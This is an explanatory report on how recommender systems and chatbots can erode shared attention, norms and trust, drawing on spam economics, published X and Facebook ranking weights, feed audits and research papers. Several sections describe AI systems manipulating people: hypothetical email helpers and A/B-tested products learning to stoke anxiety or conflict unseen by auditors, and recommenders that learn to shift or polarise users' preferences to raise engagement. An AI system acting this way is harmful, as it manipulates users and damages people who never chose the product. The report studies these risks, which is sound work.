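# How AI systems can exploit shared attention, norms and trust for private gain

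## What shared social patterns are, and how private use can damage them

Much of everyday life depends on regularities in other people's behaviour. People open their messages because enough of them are worth reading, judge what is normal by watching what others seem to do, and believe a stranger's product review because most reviewers have no reason to lie. Nobody owns these regularities or charges for their use, and software can learn them. A recommender system (software that selects and orders items for each user from a large pool, such as the videos in a feed) estimates from past reactions what will hold a person's attention. A large language model (a model trained on text that can write and converse) can produce messages that sound like the ones people have learned to trust. The operator of such a system can earn money from these regularities, but if this use weakens them, most of the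 harm falls on other people.

Economists, lawyers, computer scientists and trade officials have all written about this problem, but they use some of the same words to mean different things, so the terms need defining first.

A *shared social pattern* is a regularity in how people direct their attention, follow norms or place their trust, which many people depend on and nobody owns. *Extraction* means earning private value from a shared social pattern without paying for the damage done to it. Earning value from a pattern is not by itself extraction. For example, a newspaper that checks its facts makes money from readers' trust in newspapers, and probably leaves that trust a little stronger.

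Economists call this kind of unpaid damage an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when an honest trader makes customers more willing to trust the next trader.

A person can profit from damaging a shared pattern even when the group loses far more than that person gains. Suppose an act earns the person *b* and does damage *D*, spread evenly over the *N* people who rely on the pattern, including the person who acts. That person bears only *D/N* of the damage, and so profits whenever *b* is greater than *D/N*, while the group loses whenever *D* is greater than *b*. If a million people rely on the pattern, an act that earns one dollar stays profitable until the total damage reaches a million dollars. The model is crude, since real damage never spreads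 evenly and customers may gain something too, but the gap it shows between individual and group interests does not depend on bad intentions.

*Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's capacity for reflective choice. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the think tank CFG, uses "cognitive integrity" for a similar capacity, the capacity to think, decide and act autonomously. Manipulation and extraction can occur together, but either can also occur alone. A chatbot that flatters a lonely person into buying an expensive subscription manipulates him, but may not affect anyone else. If a thousand firms each send one truthful, unwanted email, they manipulate nobody, but together they can make an inbox useless.

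### Attention, norms and trust as goods

Spam is an everyday example of private use damaging shared attention. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so other people lost roughly $100 for each dollar of revenue. In an earlier version of the paper, Reiley and Rao found that spam's ratio was at least 100 times that of car pollution and three times that of car theft.

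These figures are old and less certain than they look. The economics blog Digitopoly, in *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), puts the spammers' benefit at around $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67 to 1. However, the cost estimate covers only the United States while the revenue covers the world, so the true ratio could be higher. Even if the true cost were half the estimate and the higher revenue figure were right, others would still lose more than thirty dollars for each dollar spammers earned.

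A café owner can exploit the norm of tipping by putting banknotes in the tip jar before opening. A customer who wants to do the usual thing sees the notes and leaves one too. This works because the money in a tip jar normally comes from customers. Once enough people know that some owners seed their jars, they can no longer learn the local custom by looking at one, and cafés that don't do this also lose out.

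A man who collects for charity door to door with a forged badge exploits people's trust in collectors. He profits only because most collectors are genuine. Households that find him out won't open the door to the next collector, who is probably genuine.

These three patterns deteriorate in different ways because they are different kinds of good. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep out those who do not pay. Attention is rival because a minute spent reading one message can't be spent on another. Each person's attention is her own, but people share the open channels into it (the inbox, the phone line, the feed). Anyone can add a message to these channels at almost no cost, and each message leaves less room for the rest. Economists associate this combination of rival use and weak exclusion with fisheries and grazing land.

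Norms and trust, by contrast, are not used up when people rely on them. A newcomer can learn a custom by watching others, and the next newcomer can still learn it the same way. One buyer's trust in reviews doesn't reduce another's. Honest use may even strengthen norms and trust. Like clean air, they are degraded by contamination rather than by the overuse that depletes a fishery. The contamination can be staged behaviour, forged badges, or a selection of genuine opinions that is unrepresentative as a whole.

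Attention and trust need different remedies because they are damaged in different ways. A rule against lying would not protect attention, since truthful messages can exhaust it if there are enough of them. Capping the number of messages would do little for trust, which a few well-placed frauds may harm more than a large volume of dull but honest messages.

Goods can also change category. Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, argued that rivalry and excludability are matters of degree and depend on technology and institutions (Paniagua, 2020, *The Ostroms and the Contestable Nature of Goods*). A spam filter, for example, makes an inbox partly excludable, but software that writes fluent, personal-sounding messages for almost nothing could make it less so.

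### Who bears the harm

*TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI (Critch and Russell, 2023), includes an invented story containing three harms that people often confuse. A company with over a billion users offers an email helper that drafts replies and privately explains to the user why each draft is a good idea. The helper receives positive feedback whenever the user sends a draft, and it gets more of this feedback when its explanation makes the user nervous. For example, when the user replies to a party invitation from Julia, the helper tells him he doesn't need to mention his other plans, because Julia might be jealous or offended. Over time, the helper learns to give more and more advice like this.

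The helper harms its user by making them anxious. It also harms Julia, who may never have used it, because she gets a guarded answer from a friend. After some years, forthright emails have become rare and people take offence more easily. The shared pattern itself has then been harmed, because even two people who both avoid the helper now write to each other in a more suspicious world.

Only the harms to non-users and to the pattern are collective. The user's anxiety may be serious, but the user chose the product and can, at least in principle, weigh the anxiety against the convenience and stop using it. A manipulative product makes that choice less free. Julia had no say. In the story, the developers end up wishing they had asked users "how are you feeling about your email today?" That survey would have picked up the user's anxiety but missed Julia, unless she was also a customer.

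The legal scholar Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, also distinguishes three harms, but she divides them differently. Her term "collective harm" can mislead, because it means the sum of individual harms to members of a group, such as people of colour against whom a biased facial recognition system discriminates. A million anxious email users would therefore suffer collective harm in her sense even if nobody else were harmed. Harm to a pattern is closer to what she calls "societal harm", which is harm to an interest that society holds beyond the sum of individual interests. For example, people who never go to court still have an interest in the integrity of the justice system. Critch and Russell's usage is looser than either, since they count harms to individuals as societal-scale once those harms are sufficiently widespread.

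Harm to a shared pattern may be nothing more than harm to people. Trust, for example, matters because people rely on it, and a complete list of the losses to everyone, present and future, would arguably leave nothing out. This makes little difference in practice because nobody can draw up that list. As Smuha points out, societal harm tends to appear late and to build up through the repeated actions of many people.

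She also explains why individual complaints do not fill the gap. People often do not know that a system has harmed them, or they find the harm too small to be worth challenging, or they have consented to it in return for some personal gain. One person's consent also does not protect the other people the practice affects. She compares this to pollution, where a resident of one city may be indifferent to a discharge that harms people in another country or a later generation. She concedes that an oil spill is far easier to see and measure than damage to democracy or the rule of law. Declining trust is similarly hard to see and measure.

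### Misuse and ordinary business

The man with the forged badge knows his signal is false and intends to profit from it. The company behind the email helper wanted people to use a feature and did not intend to profit from a false signal. The harm came from how the software encouraged that use.

Much of the worry about recommender systems concerns this second, lawful route. Sweden's National Board of Trade, Kommerskollegium, in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), attributes the risks it describes to the cumulative effects of lawful design choices. A note to the analysis specifies what these are: optimisation for engagement, attention and monetisation, as opposed to deliberate manipulation. (Engagement means recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent.)

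Both routes are relevant here because both weaken the pattern. A household that has stopped answering unknown numbers ignores fraudsters, legal telemarketers and hospitals alike. The incentive is also the same, since the algebra above does not depend on motive. The remedies differ because police and filters can target a fraudster, while a lawful firm has to change its software's objective and may lose customers to a competitor that does not.

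An accidental side effect can also become more deliberate while a product is in use. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, a firm called X-corp uses automated A/B testing, which tries out variants of a product on users and keeps whatever performs best. The system learns that the user base grows when users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, and one brings in outside auditors, who cannot make sense of the opaque system and find no fault. X-corp carries on, and the unforeseen side effect becomes something close to a policy.

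### Where the worry comes from

The oldest source is the economic analysis of commons and externalities in the tradition of Arthur Pigou and Kenneth Arrow. In *Social Externalities and Economic Analysis*, Fleurbaey, Kanbur and Viney apply that analysis to how people depend on one another socially, and argue that it has limits there. One difficulty is that lost trust has no agreed unit by which a government could tax it, as it can tax sulphur by the tonne.

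Critch and Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, came to the problem from AI safety. Most research on large-scale risk in that field had focused, they observed, on a single misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its makers or users do not share. They wanted a scheme that also covered harm from many systems interacting and from the misuse of systems that work as intended. Their taxonomy sorts harms by accountability, through a series of yes-or-no questions about the makers of the technology. It yields six types:

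1. Diffusion of responsibility: no unified group is primarily accountable, as in a tragedy of the commons.
2. Bigger than expected: the makers did not expect a major impact on society.
3. Worse than expected: the makers expected a major impact, but no substantial risk. The email helper belongs here.
4. Willful indifference: the makers anticipate harm and allow it as a side effect of a goal such as profit or influence. This is X-corp.
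5. Criminal weaponization: non-state actors build the technology to do harm.
6. State weaponization: states do so, in war or law enforcement.

Extraction can fall under several of these types, because Critch and Russell classify harms by who caused them rather than by what was damaged. Lawful optimisation for engagement fits types 1, 3 and 4 best. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a category close to type 1, gradual disempowerment, which is a slow loss of human control over systems such as the economy or culture.

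Their most useful point about shared patterns is probably about scale. If a bot persuades one person to take a lunch break in Central Park, that person has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies each persuade someone, the park becomes badly overcrowded. Their story for type 2 applies the same point to a norm. A chatbot that counsels people about stress does well in a six-month trial, and then more than half of all adults in their twenties start using it. It often advises them to get some distance from their stressors. Friends discover that they are all thinking of quitting a job or dropping out of college, each takes the others' doubts as a sign that quitting is acceptable, and whole groups leave together. The trial missed this because it had not recruited groups of friends. Both examples are fictional and show only how such harm could happen.

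Kommerskollegium sorts risks by what is being influenced. Informational risks affect the integrity of the information people receive, as when a shopping platform's recommender amplifies misleading reviews. Cognitive risks are long-term effects on how people perceive and interpret information, including gradually coming to accept distorted or extreme narratives as normal. Behavioural risks affect people's choices and actions, and cover design that creates dependence, attention manipulation and nudging. Attention falls mainly under behavioural risks and norms under cognitive risks, while trust has no category of its own.

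One of the agency's examples is "SkinnyTok", where a user who only pauses on weight-loss videos soon sees more extreme ones promoting ultra-thin ideals, and sees medical advice and recovery content less often. Another is a feed that keeps showing urgent "Buy Now, Pay Later" offers until short-term borrowing looks like the normal way to shop.

Kommerskollegium thinks EU law largely misses these risks and wants product and platform regulators to address them, and that aim has shaped its definitions. It calls the risks collective and emergent, yet it also denies that they are "abstract externalities" and describes them as the cumulative result of millions of consumer interactions. That wording suits consumer law, but it doesn't obviously cover Julia, who was never the consumer. The agency acknowledges that researchers still dispute the size and social impact of filter bubbles (information environments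 that mostly confirm what a person already believes), and that there has been little systematic measurement of any effect on trade.

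## How engagement ranking turns reactions into a feed

Kommerskollegium's concern about optimisation for engagement applies most directly to the software that orders social media feeds. Most large platforms use *engagement-based ranking*, which orders posts by how strongly the software predicts the user will react to them. Researchers usually compare it with a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

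Companies could rank posts by measures other than engagement, and many already factor in short surveys that ask users whether they want to see a given post. But engagement still dominates because survey answers are scarce, while clicks, likes and viewing times are plentiful and easier to predict (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

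### From candidate posts to a feed

X (called Twitter until July 2023) offers the best public view of such a system because it has published much of its code. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer went through the August 2026 code with the help of AI, a request for X's default "For You" feed goes through these steps:

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers, and a model retrieves them because they resemble what this user has responded to before.
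2. A model predicts how this user will respond to each candidate in about sixty ways, such as liking it, replying, copying the link, muting the author or reporting the post.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It adjusts the scores. Posts from strangers keep 75% of theirs, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, and a post that few people have seen may get a lift.
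5. It selects 50 posts, drops any that fail a final visibility check, and shows 35.

X then records what the user does with those posts. Her recent actions influence which candidate posts the system gathers next time, and engineers can use the records to train later versions of the model.

Twitter's older code had the same broad design. Its public repository, X's *the algorithm*, lists several sources of candidate posts, a neural network called the "heavy ranker", and a set of filters. In April 2023 the ranker predicted only ten kinds of engagement, according to Milli and colleagues.

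The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights. A small change in a weight can reorder a feed even if users behave as before.

### The scoring rule

If *p*₁ is the predicted probability of the first kind of reaction and *w*₁ is its weight, and so on for each of the *n* kinds, then

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Suppose a user could see either of two posts. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B is a provocative claim about politics, with a 2% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a reply. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, so A comes first. If the company raises the weight on replies to 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.02 + 0.80 = 0.82, so B comes first. With the weight on likes still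 at 1, B ranks above A whenever the weight on replies is more than about 1.14.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that X's weights multiply predicted probabilities for one particular viewer, not counts of what other people have done. The published weights of −234 for reports and 0.5 for likes therefore don't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as many people concluded. According to a comment in the code, rare actions need larger weights to affect the score at all. For a post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, weights of 0.5 and 5 add 0.025 to the score for the like and only 0.01 for the reply.

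The negative weights are a safeguard. With X's weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.41. A one in 500 chance that the user will report B lowers its score by about 0.47, to below zero. But this only works when people express their anger by reporting, muting or blocking, because an angry reply adds as much to the score as a friendly one.

Every term in the sum concerns the viewer's reactions, so the sum leaves out the effect on someone the post mocks and on what other users come to regard as normal. X runs separate filters for spam and abuse. Apart from these, the damage *D* in the algebra above affects the ranking only if it leads the viewer to do something the model predicts, such as muting the author.

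### The weights that platforms have used

In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, according to Partridge's *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works*. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, an early analysis from NYU's CSMaP research centre, lists an ordinary reply at 27, twice as high. Twitter probably revised the file. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* mentions one update soon after the release and notes that platforms change their weights often.

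X published new ranking code in January 2026 but kept the weights hidden, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reported. It released the weights in mid-August as part of a much larger batch of code, described in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A like still had a weight of 0.5, but the weight of a reply had fallen to 5. Copying a post's link, which users usually do to send it to someone, had a weight of 20. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

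Facebook does not publish its ranking code, so outsiders know about its weights mainly from leaked documents. In January 2018 the company announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments between friends, over passive viewing. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that the new formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and thirty for a significant comment.

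Facebook later cut the weight of the "angry" emoji to zero, in September 2020, according to Merrill and Oremus (2021) in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before. If that finding is right, Facebook had not needed to reward angry reactions to keep users active. Its current weights are not public.

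| Platform and date | Like | Reply or comment | Reply relative to like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1 | 30 (significant comment) | 30 times |
| Twitter, 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 27 times |
| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 times |

The ratios are only roughly comparable, since replies are rarer on some platforms than on others. Weighting replies heavily is reasonable in that they take more effort than likes and conversation is much of why people use social networks, but people also reply to things they wish they hadn't seen.

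### What users gain from personalisation

A ranking that puts the right item first saves people a search, which is very valuable on a platform with thousands or millions of items. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Netflix, using data on two million users and a catalogue of about 7,000 titles. They built a statistical model of what each user would watch on a given day, with and without a recommendation, and then simulated a switch to a simpler recommender.

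Engagement on Netflix would fall by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, by 16% if it recommended titles at random, and by 4% if it went back to the type of personalised algorithm it used ten years earlier. People would also watch a narrower range of titles under the popularity ranking or the older algorithm.

Most of the benefit came from good matching. Zielnicki and colleagues compared a user's chance of watching a title Netflix had recommended to her with an average user's chance of watching it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference reflected the first user's existing tastes, and about 42% came from the greater effect of a recommendation on someone it suited. Simply showing someone the title accounted for less than 7%. Titles with a sizeable but specific audience gained more than hits or very obscure titles.

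These are simulations, but the researchers tested the model against a randomised experiment in which Netflix changed the mix of categories it recommended. The model's predictions about which titles people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. The researchers decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit, because the model measures what people watch, not how glad they are to have watched it.

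The Netflix result is good evidence that personalisation creates private value, but it doesn't fully apply to a social feed. Picking a film on Netflix rarely leaves anyone else worse off, but other people may see an angry reply to a post, and the reply gives the post's author a reason to write another like it.

### Users who do not want what they click on

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model of how engagement can mislead even a company that wants to make its users happy. The model does not assume, as economists often do, that people's choices reveal what they want.

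Each user in the model has two sets of preferences. "System 1" is impulsive and responds to the item on the screen. "System 2" is reflective and weighs scrolling against the other things the user could be doing. When an item appeals to System 1, the user keeps scrolling, even if System 2 would prefer to stop. When it doesn't, System 2 chooses whether to stay. System 2 can also avoid the platform if it expects a visit to waste time. The company sees only how much the user consumes, so it can't tell which system is responsible for a long visit.

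In a simplified model, a user continues after each post with probability *p*, so an average visit lasts 1/(1 − *p*) posts. If each post is worth *v* to her on reflection, after subtracting the value of her time, an average visit is worth *v*/(1 − *p*).

At first *p* is 0.8 and *v* is 1, so she reads 5 posts and the visit is worth 5. The company then finds more compulsive content, which raises *p* to 0.95 but lowers *v* to 0.1. She now reads 20 posts, but the visit is worth only 2. If the company goes further, to a *p* of 0.96 and a *v* of −0.05, she reads 25 posts and loses 1.25. Each change looks like an improvement on the company's charts until she realises she is losing out and uses System 2 to decide to delete the app, which drops her engagement to zero.

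In the full model, rising engagement can be a good sign. If the posts get better, System 2 will choose to stay longer, and the user benefits. But other changes to the content can raise engagement without helping her, and the company can't tell from engagement alone which kind of change caused the rise.

An experiment gives the model some support. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations that matched what people actually wanted with recommendations that matched what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. This suggests a company could lose money in the long run by following clicks too closely, though only if its users have a better alternative.

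### An audit of Twitter's feed

The model assumes a gap between what people react to and what they want. Milli and colleagues looked for this gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

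People choose whom to follow, so someone who follows many angry accounts will see anger under any ranking. By comparing the engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, the researchers could estimate what the ranking added to users' own choices.

Tweets in the ranked feed expressed considerably more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). One SD is a measure of how much an outcome ordinarily varies within the chronological feed. For political tweets alone, the increase in anger was 0.75 SD. Ranked tweets also showed 0.24 SD more out-group animosity, Milli and colleagues' term for hostility towards political opponents, whether the tweet came from the reader's side or the other side. They were also more partisan by 0.24 SD.

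The ranking also affected readers' own feelings, though less strongly. They reported more anger after reading the ranked tweets (0.27 SD), and felt worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). They also felt a little happier (0.12 SD), so the ranking seems to have selected for strong feeling in general as well as for anger. These are reactions to single tweets, so field experiments are needed to test whether political attitudes change for longer.

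Overall, users said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so at least for politics, the ranking held people's attention with posts they said they wanted less than the chronological ones. For other posts, the ranked feed did about as well as the chronological feed or a little better.

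Milli and colleagues then built a new feed from each person's *stated preferences*, meaning what she said she wanted when asked. It contained the ten tweets she most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty she had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked one. Unfortunately, nearly all of the improvement came from showing participants fewer tweets by political opponents and fewer attacks on their own group. They still saw about as many attacks on their opponents as before. A feed like this could be more pleasant for each user and still reinforce what she already believes.

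That drawback may be fixable. When the researchers broke ties between tweets a user wanted equally by favouring those without out-group animosity, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking. A platform could search a far larger pool for civil posts by people the user disagrees with.

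The audit has other limits. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and more of them were Democrats (56% compared with 43%). They read and rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. Ranking also influences the chronological feed, since people often find accounts to follow through the ranked feed. The audit covers a single period, so if years of ranking had already led people to write angrier tweets, both feeds would contain them and the comparison would understate the total effect.

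### Values, replies and X's answer

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked a similar question about people's values. In September and October 2024, they studied 715 American users of X, sampled to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire based on a standard list of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. The researchers used a language model they had trained on human judgements to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, then checked which of these posts X was more likely to promote into the "For You" feed.

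The researchers measured alignment with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average correlation between people's own values and the posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. The average correlation between their values and the posts that X promoted was −0.15, so the algorithm was somewhat more likely to promote posts that fitted their values less well.

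The effect was mostly among Democrats, who averaged −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. A second study by the same team found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The evidence that X's ranking conflicts with users' values is therefore stronger for Democrats than for users overall. The conflict was in which posts the ranking pushed up from a pool that suited people fairly well, so it doesn't mean that the finished feed was the opposite of what they believed.

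Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the result. Participants tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies showed almost no such tendency (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and X gives replies a large weight, the system will show them more posts they object to, and their replies to those will bring still more.

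This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies with value labels, from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. If that share refers to the 961 events, the main finding is based on about 65 replies. The researchers cite a weight for replies of up to 27 times that of a like, but this figure comes from the 2023 code, and nobody outside X knows what the weight was in autumn 2024. The study is also observational, so other causes could produce the same pattern. For instance, the most popular posts on X tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, so a ranking that favours popular posts would suit Democrats less even if they never replied to anything. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

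The paper found that people like and repost posts that suit them more readily than posts they object to, and likes and reposts are far more common than replies. Stanford's coverage of the paper, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, reported instead that people react more readily to posts they object to. Members of the team have also built a tool that re-ranks feeds by the user's own values, described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

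Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied to the study in August 2026 in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke people on purpose), and wrote that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". But he said this was no longer true. According to Bier, X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for posts by friends in the previous month, and this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

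Bier's admission is probably the best evidence for the mechanism that Epstein and colleagues proposed, because he had access to X's internal data. His account of the fix doesn't contradict their findings, which are almost two years older.

Outsiders can partly see the fix. In a 13 July post quoted in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), Bier announced "a small tweak" to show people more posts from accounts that they follow and that follow them back. The August code contains a rule that matches this. Both *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's reading of the same code, describe a bonus of 15 added to the normal reply weight of 5. The total of 20 is four times the normal weight, not fifteen times, so Bier may have been describing the addition loosely.

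Even a fourfold increase could make a noticeable difference. Suppose post B, the provocative claim, comes from a stranger, so a 25% discount lowers its score from 0.41 to about 0.31. For a friend's post with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, the bonus raises the score from 0.175 to 0.625, which ranks it above post B. The bonus doesn't change post B's score, so a user with few mutual follows will see little improvement. It also helps a friend's inflammatory post as much as a friendly one if the user is equally likely to reply to both.

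No outside researcher appears to have checked whether ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Bier's statement doesn't define ragebait or explain how X measured it, and X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment. A reasonable test would be to repeat Epstein and colleagues' measurements on feeds collected after July 2026.

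## When a system is trained on the reactions it causes

The scoring rule in the previous section treats the viewer's tastes as given and estimates which posts suit them. But what viewers see can change their tastes, and the platform may then train its next model on the changed reactions. A recommender system can therefore raise its score by showing items that make viewers easier to please, as well as by finding items that suit them.

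### A ten-step example

Suppose a system shows a user one item at each of ten steps and counts the clicks. Item Y gets 0.6 clicks on average at every step. Item X gets only 0.5 the first time, but seeing it shifts the user's taste, so it gets 0.9 at every later step.

Showing Y ten times yields 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 clicks, and showing X ten times yields 0.5 + (9 × 0.9) = 8.6. A system that plans over all ten steps picks X. A *myopic* system, which looks only one step ahead, compares 0.6 with 0.5 and picks Y. The user never sees X, so the system faces the same choice at every step and keeps picking Y.

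A system needs only slight foresight to favour X. Over two steps, X yields 1.4 clicks and Y yields 1.2. Engineers often have a system discount later rewards by counting each click as a fraction *g* of a click one step earlier. If the sequence goes on indefinitely, X beats Y whenever *g* is above 0.25.

As in the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, the click counts don't show whether the user is better off. X could be a chess channel that bores a newcomer at first but leads to a lifelong hobby, or a conspiracy channel. Teachers and novelists also change people's tastes, and people are often grateful to them.

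Myopia only partly protects users. Suppose the myopic system occasionally shows a random item to keep its estimates up to date. If it shows X, the user's taste shifts, and after a few more trials the estimate for X rises above 0.6. From then on the system picks X, as the planner did, even though it never took the effect on her taste into account.

### How a change in training can reveal an incentive

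Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's inputs that the system's own behaviour causes. Such a shift can be harmless or even intended. A good collision alarm, for example, makes collisions rarer and so changes the data it receives. In news recommendation, however, the researchers regard the shift as a form of cheating, because the system has changed the task instead of solving it.

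For a recommender system, the shift can be a change in individual users' interests, as in the ten-step example, or a change in the mix of users. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may drive away its moderate readers without changing anyone's mind. The remaining readers are more alike, so the outlet's predictions about them improve.

Krueger and colleagues also call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the score. A present incentive is *revealed* if the algorithm would learn that behaviour with unlimited training, and *hidden* if it would not. In the ten-step example, the incentive to show X is present for both systems but hidden from the myopic one, at least until a random trial exposes the user to X. The danger is that engineers may reveal a hidden incentive by changing the training method, even if they keep the same measure of success.

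The researchers demonstrated this with a small game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the program's score in the current round but takes a full point off in the next. A program that always defects averages −0.5 points a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A truly myopic program should defect every time, and the ordinary myopic programs almost always did.

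The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Cooperating copies benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and spread. Each copy was still myopic, but selection favoured behaviour that brought rewards later.

Something similar may happen when companies A/B test versions of a feed for several weeks. Each version may be optimized only one step ahead, but one that happens to shift its users' tastes in a profitable direction has an advantage in the comparison. This would lead, less visibly, to the outcome in Critch and Russell's story of X-corp. However, this is an inference from a toy game, and Krueger and colleagues did not study a company.

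Even without selection among copies, myopia was hard to guarantee. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action, continued to cooperate in three of five runs although the researchers had set it to ignore all future rewards. Its present move was usually the same as its previous one, so it credited cooperation with rewards that the previous move had earned.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The rules of the simulation guaranteed some drift, because seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, but the training method affected how much drift there was. The researchers also tried moving each copy between parallel environments so that it could not benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked well in the simple games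 but failed in the news simulation.

### User tampering

Other researchers have studied systems designed to plan ahead. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, often over many steps. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call it *user tampering* when a recommender trained this way manipulates a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement.

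Their formal test compares the trained system with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect anyone's preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the trained system exploits user tampering. In the ten-step example, if recommendations had no effect on preferences, X would stay at 0.5 and the planner would choose Y. The real planner chooses X, so it meets the definition. It would also meet the definition if X were the chess channel, because the test detects reliance on influence, whether or not that influence is harmful.

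Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a recommender on five types of simulated user. It made 30 recommendations per user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for instance, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance of clicking on any other item. Each time partisan users saw an item from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on items from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

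With left-wing users, the trained system spent most of the first quarter showing left-wing and centrist items, which revealed the users' leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing items, which these users rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left. In the second half it showed left-wing items, which they now clicked on more often. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. Centrists, whose tastes the system could not usefully shift, mostly saw centrist items.

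The polarising effect was part of the simulation, so the experiment can't show that real users would react this way. The strategy also gained surprisingly little over a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when a safer one was about as good. But it also means a company facing users like these would have given up little by choosing the safer strategy.

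### Judging a feed by the tastes people started with

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to detect such effects before a company launches a new recommender. They simulated users whose preferences could move around a circle, and they made users in some regions of the circle choose less randomly than users elsewhere. A recommender could therefore get more engagement by shifting users' preferences into those regions.

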